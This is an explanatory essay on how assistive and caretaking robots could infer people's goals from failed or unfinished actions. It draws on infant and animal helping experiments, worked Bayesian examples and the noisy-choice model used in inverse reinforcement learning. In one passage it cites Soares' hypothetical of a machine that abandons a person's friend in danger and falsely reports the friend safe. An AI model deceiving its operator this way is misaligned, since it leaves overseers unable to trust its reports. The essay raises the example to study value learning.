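# Inferring what people want from failed or unfinished actions: human-error models for assistive and caretaking robots

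## What an unachieved goal tells an observer

Goal inference means working out what a person is trying to achieve from what they do. People do this constantly, and a robot that fetches, lifts, feeds or tidies for someone must do some version of it too. Speech helps, but as *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) points out, a person may state a broad goal and leave many practical details unsaid. When the person succeeds, an observer can usually infer those details from the result. For example, someone who fills a kettle and switches it on wanted hot water. But when the person fails or stops halfway, the result no longer shows what they were trying to achieve.

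Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, had a man carry a stack of magazines to a closed cabinet. His arms were full, so the stack bumped against the doors instead of going in. They found that 18-month-old infants would open the doors for him. *Building machines that better understand human goals*, an MIT news article (Gordon, 2020), adds that he banged the stack against the door several times and then made a puzzled noise. What should a robot watching him conclude about what he wants?

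### Six readings of one bump

At least six accounts fit what the robot saw.

- He never wanted the cabinet open. The psychologists Bridgers and Gweon (2018), in *Means-Inference as a Source of Variability in Early Helping*, note that he might be manoeuvring around it, or bumping it for fun. He might also be trying to heave the stack onto the top.
- He wanted it open and has given up. Either he no longer cares where the magazines go, or he would still like them put away and has stopped trying.
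- He slipped. His plan was sound (pin the stack to his chest, free two fingers, hook the handle), but the stack shifted and hit the door.
- He planned badly. He did exactly what he meant to do, and it couldn't work, because he set off with both arms full towards a door that needs a hand. Gordon's example of this is someone who doesn't realise that opening the refrigerator may take two free hands.
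- He held a false belief. He thought the doors were open, or that they would swing inwards at a push.
- He was physically unable. He knows the doors are shut and he knows what to do about it, but his grip or his shoulder won't do it. Unlike a slip, this will probably happen again on the next try.

The accounts can also combine. A man with a weak grip may plan badly and then give up.

Different reasons for leaving an action unfinished can look identical to an observer. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), a study of how people judge robots that fail, includes a condition called a lapse, in which the robot moves towards a bottle, freezes, and eventually returns to its resting position. A person who had the same lapse would look just like someone who had changed their mind.

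The differences matter because the right help depends on why the action failed. Bridgers and Gweon describe an experiment in which two- and three-year-olds learned that some toys played music when someone pressed a yellow button, that a red button on the other side did nothing, and that one toy was broken. An adult then pressed a button, got no music and asked for help. If she had pressed the yellow button, the children fetched her a different toy. If she had pressed the red one, they turned her toy over and showed her the yellow button. She had told them that she wanted music, so her goal was clear in both cases and only the reason for her failure differed.

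*MindHelper* (2026) builds the same distinction into a set of assistance tasks for a robot. If a person is searching for an object in the wrong place, the robot has to work out where the object is. If the person can't carry out a step, the robot does it for them. In the cabinet example, opening the doors helps the man if he planned badly, but would be odd if he was only trying to get past.

### Goals, intentions, preferences and rewards

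"Wanted" is a loose word, and it covers several things that can come apart when someone fails.

A goal is a state of the world that a person is trying to bring about, in this case having the magazines in the cabinet. An intention is closer to the action. The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans. The man intends to walk over and open the doors, though he may not have decided how to open them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention sets out a view on which someone midway through a task intends to finish it in the same way that they intend a future action they haven't begun. So the man can fully have both the goal and the intention while the doors are still shut. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) adopts Bratman's idea and models people as having explicit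 partial plans, which may be bad ones.

A preference is different again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) characterises it as a subjective comparison in which a person ranks X above Y. Someone can have a preference without trying to satisfy it. For example, they can prefer a tidy room but never tidy it.

Economists have long argued about whether preferences are anything more than choices. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choice alone, without reference to mental states. Under the simplest rule in that tradition, a person who chooses X when Y is also available likes X at least as much as Y. By this rule, a man who walks away from the cabinet still holding the magazines seems to like carrying them at least as much as putting them away. But the rule applies only if putting them away was one of his options, and the robot doesn't know whether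 it was. His shoulder might have kept him from opening the door, or he might have thought it was locked and believed he couldn't put the magazines away.

Mentalists, by contrast, hold that preferences are states of mind, while choices are actions. They point out that people have preferences about things they can't choose between, such as which lottery prize they win. This view is more useful for a robot that serves people with physical limitations, because it allows for wishes that no action expresses.

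An engineer represents all this in a model with a reward function. It gives a number to each state or action, and higher numbers represent outcomes that the person prefers. The crudest reward function for a goal gives 1 when the goal holds and 0 otherwise, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use scores of this kind. A man who struggles with the cabinet and fails then scores 0, the same as a man who stayed in his chair, so any evidence about what the first man wanted has to come from how he acted.

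### Learning what someone values from what they do

Value learning means getting a machine to learn what people care about from evidence, instead of from a list its programmers wrote. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, compares it to recognising cats in video. Nobody can write a good rule for what a cat looks like, so programmers train a recogniser on examples. Soares is concerned with superintelligent machines, whose hand-written goals would leave out things that people care about. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that an optimiser will often set the variables its objective omits to extreme values. The same problem occurs in simpler machines, such as a robot that clears away a half-finished jigsaw when told to clear the table.

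In comments to Gordon, Russell recommends a machine that "knows that it doesn't know what we want" and treats human behaviour as evidence about it. How much the machine needs to find out depends on its job. *What is ambitious value learning?*, a forum post, describes the most ambitious version, in which the learned values would define how an AI system ought to behave, even if nobody could compute the answer in practice. A caretaking robot can manage by inferring which of a handful of goals the person it is helping has at that moment.

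Inverse reinforcement learning, the best-known technical approach, searches for a reward function that would account for observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that collects a lot of reward under a given reward function. In outline, the robot takes a candidate reward function, works out what a person with that reward function would do, compares this with what the person actually did, and repeats this for the other candidates.

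Failure causes trouble at the middle step. The robot observes only behaviour, never a reward function, so it needs a human model to connect the two. This model is the robot's assumption about how a person's goals, beliefs and limits produce their actions. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the early work assumed that people act optimally. Soares raises the further difficulty that people react to what they believe, not to what is true. He imagines an operator whose friend needs a hiding place. The machine abandons the friend somewhere dangerous, reports that the friend is safe, and uses what it saved to make the operator's life pleasant. An operator who trusts the report may look perfectly content.

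### Bayes' rule at the cabinet

Bayes' rule is the arithmetic for weighing one explanation against another. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds of 3 to 1 are the same as a probability of 3/4. The prior odds compare "he wants the magazines in the cabinet" with "he doesn't" before the robot has seen the bump. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed behaviour under the human model if he wants them there, divided by its probability if he doesn't. The posterior odds compare the same two possibilities after the robot has seen the bump.

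All the figures below are invented. We assume even prior odds, 1 to 1, and a probability of 0.02 that a man without the wish would bump the doors in this way.

Now suppose the robot uses a human model in which people always achieve what they want. Under this model, a man who wanted the magazines inside would have got them inside, so the likelihood of failure given that wish is 0. The ratio is 0 ÷ 0.02 = 0, and the robot rules the wish out. A stronger prior doesn't change this. If the robot had watched him fill the cabinet every morning for a year, it might start with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of the wish, but multiplying them by 0 would still give 0. Later evidence couldn't raise the odds again.

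Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that one family of methods, which uses planning software to recognise people's plans, assumes that goals are always achievable. These methods can't infer a person's likely goal after a failure the person can't undo.

Suppose instead that the model allows for error, and gives this sort of fumbling a likelihood of 0.2 if he has the wish. The likelihood ratio is then 0.2 ÷ 0.02 = 10, and the posterior odds are 10 to 1. The failure has raised the probability that he wants the magazines in the cabinet from 0.50 to 10/11, or about 0.91. It does so even though only one in five people with the wish would fumble like that, because people without the wish do it a tenth as often.

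Not every failure is evidence of desire. If the man sits in his chair all afternoon with the magazines on his lap, he also fails to fill the cabinet. If that behaviour has a likelihood of 0.05 with the wish and 0.9 without it, the probability of the wish drops to about 0.05. The result also depends on the prior. If people who approach this cabinet want it open only one time in ten, the same bump yields a probability of about 0.53.

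The 0.2 also combines several possible causes of failure. Suppose it consists of 0.10 for a bad plan, 0.05 for a false belief, 0.03 for a slip and 0.02 for a bodily limit. Then, with even prior odds on whether he wants the cabinet open, the robot should put about 0.45 on the bad plan, 0.23 on the false belief, 0.14 on the slip and 0.09 on the bodily limit, with the remaining 0.09 on his never having had the wish. So the robot can be fairly sure that he wants the cabinet open, even though its best explanation of why it is still closed is more likely wrong than right. These figures apply only to the moment of the bump. If he then puts the magazines on the floor and leaves, the robot needs new likelihoods for leaving, because he may have given up in the meantime.

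### The wish denied and the refusal ignored

Tan Zhi-Xuan, then a doctoral student at MIT and the first author of the 2020 paper, told Gordon that if a machine can't account for mistakes, it could take people's failure to reach their larger aims as a sign that the aims "weren't desired after all." Zhi-Xuan's example was social media, where algorithms feed on people's reflexive and unplanned use and lead them towards dependency and polarisation. If someone means to spend less time on a site but keeps scrolling, a naive observer would take all that scrolling as evidence that they never meant to cut back.

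The paper itself makes the same point about people's goals and values at large. Gaps open up, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write, between people's goals and their intentions, their intentions and their actions, their beliefs and their conclusions, and their ideals and their practices. Most of the cabinet readings fall into one of these gaps. (Their own remedy was a model of a person who plans only a few steps ahead.)

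A model can make this mistake even when the likelihood isn't exactly 0. If it sets the probability of fumbling too low, and gives the bump a likelihood of 0.002 instead of 0.2 when the man has the wish, the posterior probability that he has the wish falls from 0.91 to 0.09, even though nothing else in the calculation has changed.

The opposite danger is overcorrecting. In another example with invented figures, a woman pushes away the spoon a feeding robot offers her at lunchtime. The robot starts with odds of 9 to 1 that she wants to eat, but its human model attributes so much to clumsiness that it gives a push a likelihood of 0.3 whether she wants the food or not. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability that she wants to eat stays at 0.9 and the robot offers the spoon again. Every further push also multiplies the odds by 1, so the robot keeps offering the spoon and she has no way to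 refuse that it can register.

If a model assumes that people who want their lunch push it away only 2 times in 100, one push lowers the probability that someone wants their lunch from 0.9 to about 0.38. A second push lowers it to below 0.04 if it counts as independent evidence.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn that assistive uses risk reducing people's autonomy, and they ask for care to secure the willing consent of those who receive the help. The same problem arises in philosophical theories of welfare that count only a person's "core" or well-considered preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, paternalism is hard to avoid if somebody else decides which preferences those are. A robot that treats every refusal as an error is making that decision. It will also miss ordinary changes of mind, and the encyclopedia gives several reasons to think that people's preferences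 do change over time.

Raising the model's tolerance for all errors would help it infer what the man at the cabinet wants, but would also lead it to treat the woman's refusal of the spoon as a failed attempt to eat. The model needs to assign different likelihoods to different ways of not reaching a goal, so that it treats bumping into a door with full arms as evidence that the person wants it open, and a palm against a spoon as evidence that the person doesn't want the food.

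## Telling a thwarted attempt from an absent or abandoned wish

A robot needs cues that distinguish a bump with full arms from a palm against a spoon before it can assign them different likelihoods. Research on infants and animals is a good place to look for them. Infants can't ask an adult what he was trying to do, so those who respond sensibly to a failed action must be using cues in the scene. Psychologists have run experiments of this kind for three decades, and they still disagree about how much those cues come from the person and how much from the objects.

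### Completing an act that nobody completed

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested forty 18-month-olds with five objects from his laboratory, so no child could have played with them before. The objects were a dumbbell-shaped toy that came apart with a firm pull, a box with a recessed button and a stick to press it, a loop that fitted over a prong, a string of beads that went into a cylinder, and a plastic square with a hole that fitted over a peg.

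He randomly assigned the children to four groups of ten. Each child had 20 seconds with each object, and the groups differed in what they saw beforehand.

- Full demonstration: an adult performed the act three times.
- Failed attempt: the adult tried three times and never managed it. His hand slipped off the dumbbell, the stick came down beside the button, and the beads fell outside the cylinder.
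- Handling control: the adult handled the objects for just as long but did something irrelevant, such as pushing the ends of the dumbbell inwards.
- Baseline: the children saw no demonstration at all.

The children who saw failed attempts produced the intended act in 40 of 50 trials, although they had never seen the result. Those who saw the act succeed produced it in 38 of 50 trials, and the two control groups produced it in 10 and 12 of 50.

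The children in the failed-attempt group could have copied the misses instead. In the handling control, nine of the ten children reproduced at least one of the adult's pointless movements, so they could copy an action that led nowhere. The failed-attempt group also wasn't just extending a path they had watched. The stick missed the button to the left, then to the right, then too high, and only the idea that someone was aiming at the button connects those movements to it. The adult kept his face neutral and said nothing about failing, which left the repeated, effortful tries as the main cue. When a child's own hands slipped off the dumbbell, the child immediately pulled harder and stopped only when it came apart.

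In a second experiment, sixty more children watched either a woman's hand slip off the dumbbell or mechanical pincers make the same movement. After watching the woman, 60% pulled the toy apart, compared with 10% after watching the machine. Meltzoff concluded that 18-month-olds see people's behaviour in terms of goals, but he left open whether they also think of intentions as states of mind. He had no group that watched the machine succeed, so some of the difference could come from children being less inclined to copy machines.

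Later studies found limits to this result. Bellagamba and Tomasello (1999), in *Re-enacting intended acts*, repeated the test and found that 18-month-olds completed the failed acts but 12-month-olds seldom did. Pace, in *Re-enactment of intended acts from a video presentation*, showed 18- and 24-month-olds failed attempts on a screen, and even the older children seldom completed the acts. Children who did better also tended to share more attention with the experimenter as they watched.

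### When the object suggests the act

You can more or less see what to do with beads and a cylinder by looking at them. Psychologists use the term "affordance" for an action that an object invites. Affordances offer a rival explanation of Meltzoff's result, which is that perhaps the failed attempts taught the children about the objects and nothing about the adult. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, tested this with replicas of his five objects.

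They added two new conditions, neither of which contained a failed attempt. In one, infants saw an object before and after the act, but a cardboard screen hid the act itself. (For the buzzer, infants only heard the result.) In the other, the experimenter held the relevant parts about a centimetre apart for ten seconds, for example with the beads hanging above the cylinder, and then put them back. Infants were about 19 months old in the first experiment and about 17 months old in the second, with ten in each group. The table gives the share of trials in which infants produced the target act, either at any time in the 20 seconds or as their first action.

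| What the infants saw | Any time, 19 months | Any time, 17 months | First action, 19 months | First action, 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full demonstration | 76% | 70% | 60% | 62% |
| Failed attempt | 54% | 44% | 32% | 24% |
| Start and end states only | 48% | 39% | 26% | 16% |
| Parts held close together | not tested | 48% | not tested | 28% |
| Irrelevant handling | 25% | not tested | 12% | not tested |

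Over the full 20 seconds, infants who had seen a failed attempt did no better, statistically, than infants who had seen only the start and end states or the parts held together. The first actions are awkward for Meltzoff too. An infant who has worked out what the adult wanted should presumably do that first, but after a failed attempt most infants started with something else. Huang and colleagues suggest that they were exploring the objects and came across the act that way. (Meltzoff had looked through his own videotapes for this kind of groping and found none.)

 

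With only ten infants in a group, a failure to find a difference is weak evidence that there isn't one. At 19 months, the failed-attempt group did better than the irrelevant-handling group, but the group that saw only the start and end states did not clearly do so. Affordances also don't easily explain why children pulled the dumbbell apart after seeing a hand slip but not after seeing pincers slip. Still, Meltzoff's test can't show how much the children were inferring what the adult intended, because a child who attended only to the objects could also do well on it.

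A robot could do well on Meltzoff's objects without any model of the person. Suppose engineers train one on thousands of hours of kitchen video, and it learns that beads go into cylinders and hot water goes onto teabags. When it sees a half-finished arrangement, it completes it in the usual way. This would often be useful in a real kitchen, because people usually want the usual thing. But if a woman holds a cup near the kettle because she is moving it out of the way, the robot will fill it. Counting successful completions wouldn't reveal this problem. A better test keeps the objects the same and changes what the person is trying to do.

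### Same objects, different reasons

Warneken and Tomasello built their helping experiment this way. They gave 24 infants ten tasks, including the one with the man and the magazines. Each task had a control in which much the same thing happened but the man had no problem. In the cabinet control, he bumped into the doors while trying to lift the magazines onto the cabinet. In other controls, he threw a marker on the floor on purpose instead of dropping it, or put a book beside a stack instead of letting it slip off. Each infant saw five tasks with the problem and five without, so the comparison for each task was between 12 infants who saw the problem and 12 who saw the control.

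In six of the ten tasks, including the cabinet, the marker and the books, the infants gave the relevant help significantly more often when the man had a problem. In the other four, the difference was not significant. Of the 24 infants, 22 helped at least once.

The controls rule out several simpler explanations. An infant who just likes opening cabinets, wants to put the scene back as it was, or wants to see the man repeat his trick should act the same way in both versions. So should a robot that completes the usual action, because both versions have a man with magazines and a closed cabinet, and the usual action there is to open the doors.

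Most of the helping didn't depend on a request or even a glance at the infant, since 84% of it came in the first ten seconds, when the man looked only at the object. He then began looking back and forth between the object and the infant, and after 20 seconds he also named his problem ("My marker!"). We can't tell from the experiment which cue the infants used, because the man's movements, his reaching and his face all changed together between the two versions.

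Warneken and Tomasello also tested three young, human-raised chimpanzees. All three fetched things that a person was reaching for, but they didn't reliably help with obstacles, wrong results or wrong methods. The researchers suggest that an outstretched arm makes the goal and the remedy easy to see.

### Unwilling or unable

Another group of experiments also keeps the outcome for the observer fixed. Someone who has been handing over food or toys stops, either because she won't continue or because she can't, and the observer gets nothing in both cases.

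Call, Hare and colleagues (2004), in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, tested whether chimpanzees distinguish a person who won't give them food from one who can't. Tomasello (2022), in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, explains that the unwilling person stared at the food, ate it, or teased the chimpanzee with it, and that each of these actions was matched with two similar-looking unable versions. To match the teasing, for instance, the person either dropped the food so that it rolled back or tried to push it through a hole that was too small. The chimpanzees left earlier and produced more behaviours, such as begging, when the person was unwilling.

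Infants make a similar distinction by 9 months. In *Unwilling versus unable* (Behne, Carpenter and colleagues, 2005), 9-, 12- and 18-month-olds reached and looked away more when an adult wouldn't give them a toy than when she couldn't. Six-month-olds showed no such difference. These results are compatible with Bellagamba and Tomasello's finding that 12-month-olds seldom completed failed acts, because waiting patiently is easier for a child than working out the missing act and performing it.

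The animal results are mixed. In *Unwilling or unable?* (Völter, Lonardo and colleagues, 2023), chimpanzees left sooner when a person teased them with food than when the person clumsily dropped it, but not significantly sooner than when something blocked the person. Their begging differed between teasing and blocking, but not between teasing and clumsiness. Neither measure therefore distinguished an unwilling person from an unable one in both comparisons.

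Völter and colleagues ran their own version with 48 pet dogs, then a second experiment with 48 more. A person offered sausage through a hole in a clear panel. The dogs waited longer when she kept dropping it than when she kept snatching it back, and the second experiment replicated this. But in the first experiment they were least patient when a sheet of plastic blocked the holes, although she was still trying to feed them. Dogs could behave this way by tracking how likely food is to arrive, without any view about what the person wants. In the second experiment a different person played each role, and afterwards the dogs showed no preference for the clumsy one, approaching her first 47% of the time and following her pointing 46% of the time.

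Macaques' behaviour is similarly hard to interpret. In *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, Canteloup and Meunier (2017) tested 15 Tonkean macaques, which spent about 35% of the time grabbing at a raisin when the person was unwilling to give it, against 14% when a shutter covered the feeding hole. The shutter alone could explain this difference, since it left little point in grabbing whatever the person intended. The macaques also looked away more from the unable person, the opposite of what infants and dogs did in the comparison between teasing and dropping. Canteloup and Meunier credit the monkeys with reading movements and physical constraints, and they cite another experiment in which the same species gave no sign of recognising people's goals.

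A caretaking robot needs more than a correct prediction that the cabinet will stay shut, because it could make that prediction without knowing whether the man still wants the cabinet open.

### What a robot could watch for

Taken together, the experiments suggest five cues, with uneven support.

- **Retrying.** This was the main cue in Meltzoff's failed attempts. Tries that miss in different directions are more telling than identical ones, because a shared target is the simplest thing that connects them.
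- **Effort.** Tomasello describes an experiment in which a person struggled to open one plastic egg, banging and biting it, and handled another without interest. Apes of all four great ape species picked the first egg as the one with food in it. They had no such preference when they already knew that both eggs were empty.
- **Gaze.** Warneken and Tomasello's man kept looking at the thing he needed, and most infants who helped did so before he looked at them. Nobody in these studies varied gaze alone, so its separate contribution is unclear.
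- **Surprise.** Canteloup and Meunier describe a study in which infants of 14 to 18 months copied actions that an adult followed with "There!" more than actions followed by "Whoops!" Meltzoff's neutral adult shows that an observer can manage without this cue.
- **Correction.** A person who picks up what she dropped and tries again has treated the result as wrong. The man who set a book beside the stack and left it there had not, and infants left it there too.

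These cues work best for people who can move freely and show what they feel. Someone with a stiff face may show no surprise, and someone in pain may not try again. Apathy can also keep people from trying for something they still want, which matters a great deal in dementia care.

### How much one retry is worth

An example with invented figures shows how a robot could use the strongest of these cues. A man has bumped the cabinet with his magazines, and the robot assigns probabilities to three readings: 0.5 to "thwarted" (he still wants the magazines inside and is still trying to put them there), 0.3 to "gave up" and 0.2 to "never wanted it".

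The robot then watches for a minute to see whether he tries again. Its human model gives a retry a likelihood of 0.7 if he is thwarted and 0.05 under each of the other readings. (People do sometimes bump a door twice by accident.) If he tries again, the robot multiplies each prior by its likelihood:

- thwarted: 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35
- gave up: 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015
- never wanted it: 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01

These add up to 0.375, and dividing each by the total gives 0.93, 0.04 and 0.03. One retry has nearly settled the matter.

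If he doesn't try again, the likelihoods are 0.3, 0.95 and 0.95. The products are 0.15, 0.285 and 0.19, and the posteriors are 0.24, 0.46 and 0.30. The probability of "thwarted" has fallen, but only to about one in four. A retry would be stronger evidence than the lack of one. A thwarted man is 14 times as likely to retry as a man in either of the other two cases, while a man in either of those cases is only about three times as likely as a thwarted man not to retry.

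The figure of 0.7 also has to suit the person. If the man is frail and tries again within a minute only one time in five, not seeing a retry lowers the probability of "thwarted" only from 0.5 to 0.46. A robot that used the figure for a healthy adult would dismiss his wishes too quickly.

The model gives a retry the same likelihood under "gave up" and "never wanted it", so their odds stay at 3 to 2 whether or not the man retries. His effort before the bump can separate them. Suppose the robot sees no retry but recalls that the man struggled across the room with the stack, which has a likelihood of 0.6 if he ever wanted the magazines inside and 0.05 if he didn't. If we treat the two cues as independent under each reading, the probabilities become 0.33 for "thwarted", 0.63 for "gave up" and 0.04 for "never wanted it". The robot can now be confident that he wanted the magazines inside at some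 point, but much less confident that he still does.

### Letting a goal lapse

That last distinction depends on time, and a model in which goals never change handles it badly. Suppose the robot checks once a minute and considers only whether the man has the goal, starting from even odds and using the same likelihoods. He tries ten times in ten minutes and then sits down. Each try multiplied the odds that he has the goal by 14, so they are now almost 300 billion to 1. Each quiet minute divides them by only about 3.2, so they would take 23 quiet minutes to fall below even. The robot would then infer that he had never wanted the cabinet filled, rather than that he had given up.

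The remedy is to allow for the possibility that he has dropped the goal. Before each new observation, the robot multiplies the probability that he is still pursuing the goal by 1 − h, where h is the chance that he dropped it since the last check. It adds the probability it removed to "no longer pursuing" and then applies Bayes' rule as before. This is a simple hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state can change over time and the observer has only indirect evidence of it.

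With h at 0.1 per minute, ten retries raise the probability that he is still pursuing the goal to about 0.99 but no higher, because he could always have stopped since the last check. One quiet minute lowers it to 0.72, and a second quiet minute lowers it to 0.37. The retries are still evidence that he had the goal, but they no longer outweigh what he is doing now. The probability also falls while the robot isn't watching. If it is 0.93 when the robot leaves the room, it should be 0.33 when the robot returns ten minutes later.

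The choice of h matters as much as the likelihoods. If h is too low, the robot keeps pushing help on someone who has moved on, and if it is too high, the robot treats every rest as a change of mind. A fixed rate is also crude, because people tend to stop for reasons. A designer could add a small chance that a lapsed goal returns, to account for people who sit down to catch their breath.

One way to model why people stop is to assume that a person keeps trying while the expected benefit of another try exceeds the effort it takes. Suppose the man estimates his chance of success as 1/(n + 2) after n failures, a textbook formula for someone who starts with no idea of the odds. Filling the cabinet is worth 10 to him, and each try takes effort equivalent to 3 on the same scale. His first try is worth 10 × 1/2 = 5 and his second about 3.3, so he makes both. A third would be worth 2.5, so he stops.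 If filling the cabinet were worth 20, he would stop after five tries. In this model, stopping puts a rough upper limit on how much he wants the cabinet filled, given the effort involved, but doesn't show that he doesn't want it filled.

One-year-olds seem to reason along similar lines. In *Dangerous Ground*, Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022) showed 32 infants of about 13 months a cartoon character that jumped over trenches to reach two targets. To reach one target, it jumped a shallow trench but backed away from a medium one. To reach the other, it jumped a medium trench but backed away from a deep one. When the trenches disappeared and the character could choose freely, the infants looked longer if it chose the target for which it had risked less (24.6 seconds against 21.5), which researchers usually take as a sign of surprise. The effect was modest, and 10-month-olds didn't show it consistently.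 But it suggests that the older infants took turning back as a sign that the jump was too dangerous, and still expected the character to want the target once the danger was gone.

A robot could apply this to the man who has sat down with his magazines. He has stopped pursuing the goal, so the lapse model rightly gives a low probability to another attempt. The robot should separately estimate whether he would still like the magazines put away, and lower that estimate more slowly if he stopped because the doors were too much trouble. The robot can remove most of that effort by opening the doors. If he then gets up and fills the cabinet, he still wanted the magazines put away after he had stopped trying.

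## The noisy-choice model and why it misreads failure

The examples so far used likelihoods picked by hand, such as 0.7 for a retry. Nobody could pick a likelihood by hand for everything a person might do in a kitchen, so a robot needs a rule that gives one for any action under any goal. The usual rule is the noisy-choice model, which engineers call the Boltzmann model because it borrows a formula from physics. It assumes that people mostly choose the better action and choose an action less often the worse it is.

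### The formula

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a, g))

- P(a | s, g) is the probability that a person in situation s, with goal g, takes action a.
- Q(s, a, g) is the value of that action, meaning the total reward the person can expect if they take it now and act well from then on. If each step costs 1 point, a value of −10 means that the goal is ten steps away by this route.
- exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.
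- The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The robot works out exp(β · Q) for every available action, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.
- β is the rationality parameter, which sets how reliably the person picks the better action.

With two actions, only the gap between their values matters. The odds that the person takes the better one are exp(β × gap) to 1. If one route is two steps shorter and β is 1, the odds are about 7.4 to 1, a probability of 0.88. If β is 0, the person is equally likely to take either action. As β grows, the probability of taking the better one approaches 1. β can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

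The two dangers described earlier occur at the extremes of β. The robot rules out the goal a person was pursuing when they failed if β is very high, and it can't recognize a refusal if β is 0.

### Where it came from and why it lasts

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces the noisy-choice formula to the choice axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce, under which the probability of choosing an option is its desirability divided by the total desirability of all the options. The formula follows if desirability grows exponentially with reward.

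After the early work that assumed optimal behaviour, several groups arrived at the exponential formula at about the same time, for different reasons. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) combined prior knowledge with evidence from an expert's actions to get a probability for each possible reward function, which requires a likelihood for each action. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) derived the same exponential from the principle of matching what is known about the demonstrations and otherwise assuming as little as possible. It modelled real driving and navigation, where the data are noisy and a single wrong turn would violate an assumption of perfect behaviour. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called a descendant of this method the most popular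 form of inverse reinforcement learning at the time.

The model has lasted partly because it is simple. It has one adjustable number and gives every action a likelihood above 0. It also treats many kinds of evidence the same way. A demonstration is a noisy choice among all the things the person could have done, an answer to "this one or that one?" is a noisy choice between two options, and pressing a stop button is a noisy choice of when to press it. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses this scheme for six kinds of feedback, including ratings and corrections.

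Newer, more elaborate models often still contain the noisy-choice formula. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a robot imagines a person who acts alone according to the formula, then a simple robot that learns from that person, and then a person who chooses actions partly to teach the simple robot. The real robot responds to this last person, but its interpretation of behaviour still depends on the first, who makes mistakes only at random.

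### The wasted key

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested goal inference on a puzzle in which a player collects gems from a maze with locked doors and single-use keys. The example below uses the same kind of puzzle with invented figures.

A player holds one key and stands in front of a door. Gem A is behind this door and a second one. She can reach gem A if she first walks round to fetch another key, which the model values at −10. If she opens the door now, she uses up her only key and can never get the other, which the model values at −50. Gem B is just behind the first door. She can reach it by opening the door now, valued at −8, or by taking a longer route, valued at −10.

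She wants gem A, doesn't think about the second door, and opens the first one. The robot considers A and B equally likely beforehand.

| β | Probability that she opens the door if she wants A | Probability that she opens it if she wants B | Strength of the evidence for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about e^−40, or 4 in a billion billion | 0.88 | about 200 million billion to 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 4.4 to 1 |
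| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.3 to 1 |

At β = 1 the robot is almost certain of the wrong goal. Lowering β weakens this error, but no setting makes the robot count the opened door as evidence for A. For any β above 0, the model gives her less than an even chance of opening the door if she wants A, and more than an even chance if she wants B. The value of −50 is also arbitrary. An engineer who chose −500 for an unreachable goal would need a β a tenth as large to get similar results.

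A low β also weakens the robot's other inferences. Suppose A and B lie in opposite directions, and a step towards one is worth 2 points more than a step away from it. At β = 1, two steps towards A favour A over B by about 55 to 1. At β = 0.05, she would need to take about 23 steps towards A to favour it by even 10 to 1.

She opened the door on purpose and would probably do it again if someone put her back at the start, because her mistake was in the plan. But Q is calculated as if she works out the consequences of every action correctly, so the model can treat the opened door only as a random lapse that lost her 40 points. Her careful footsteps fit a high β and her use of the key fits a β close to 0, and a single β can't represent both. The man at the cabinet presents the same problem if he planned badly.

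Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) found in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* that people watching a failure of this kind recognised the player's goal as soon as she opened the door, while the noisy-choice model lowered the probability of that goal.

### Estimating β while the person acts

One repair is to let β vary. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) reinterprets β as the robot's confidence in its model of the person. If someone walks straight towards a destination the robot knows about, β goes up and the robot predicts a narrow range of paths. If she swerves for no reason the robot can see, β goes down and the range widens.

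The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them by Bayes' rule after each movement. Between updates it moves these probabilities closer to equal, so that old behaviour counts for less. This works much like the hidden Markov model in which a goal can lapse.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter drone that had to cross the same room. They compared the adaptive method with fixed settings of β = 0.05 and β = 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three methods did about equally well. When people stepped around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the adaptive drone kept further away from them than the other two and arrived sooner. When people headed for a destination that wasn't on the drone's list, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster.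 Because the walks were recorded, the experiment didn't test how people in a real room might react to the drone.

An assistive robot needs to know more than a drone, which only needs to know where not to fly. To see the difference, we can let the robot in the key example infer the goal and β together, where β is either 1 or 0.05. It starts with even odds on both. After the player opens the door, the robot gives gem B a probability of 0.92, and its probability for the higher β rises from 0.50 to 0.58. It becomes more confident in its model because someone who wanted B would have opened the door.

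Now suppose she takes five steps past gem B towards the second door. If she wanted B, each of these steps would be 2 points worse than turning back. If she wanted A, which is now out of reach, her choice of step would make no difference, so the model gives each step a probability of 0.5. The probability of the higher β falls to about 0.001. The robot can now tell that its model explains her badly, which might be enough to make it stop and ask. But it still gives gem B a probability of 0.77, so estimating β has not shown it what she wants.

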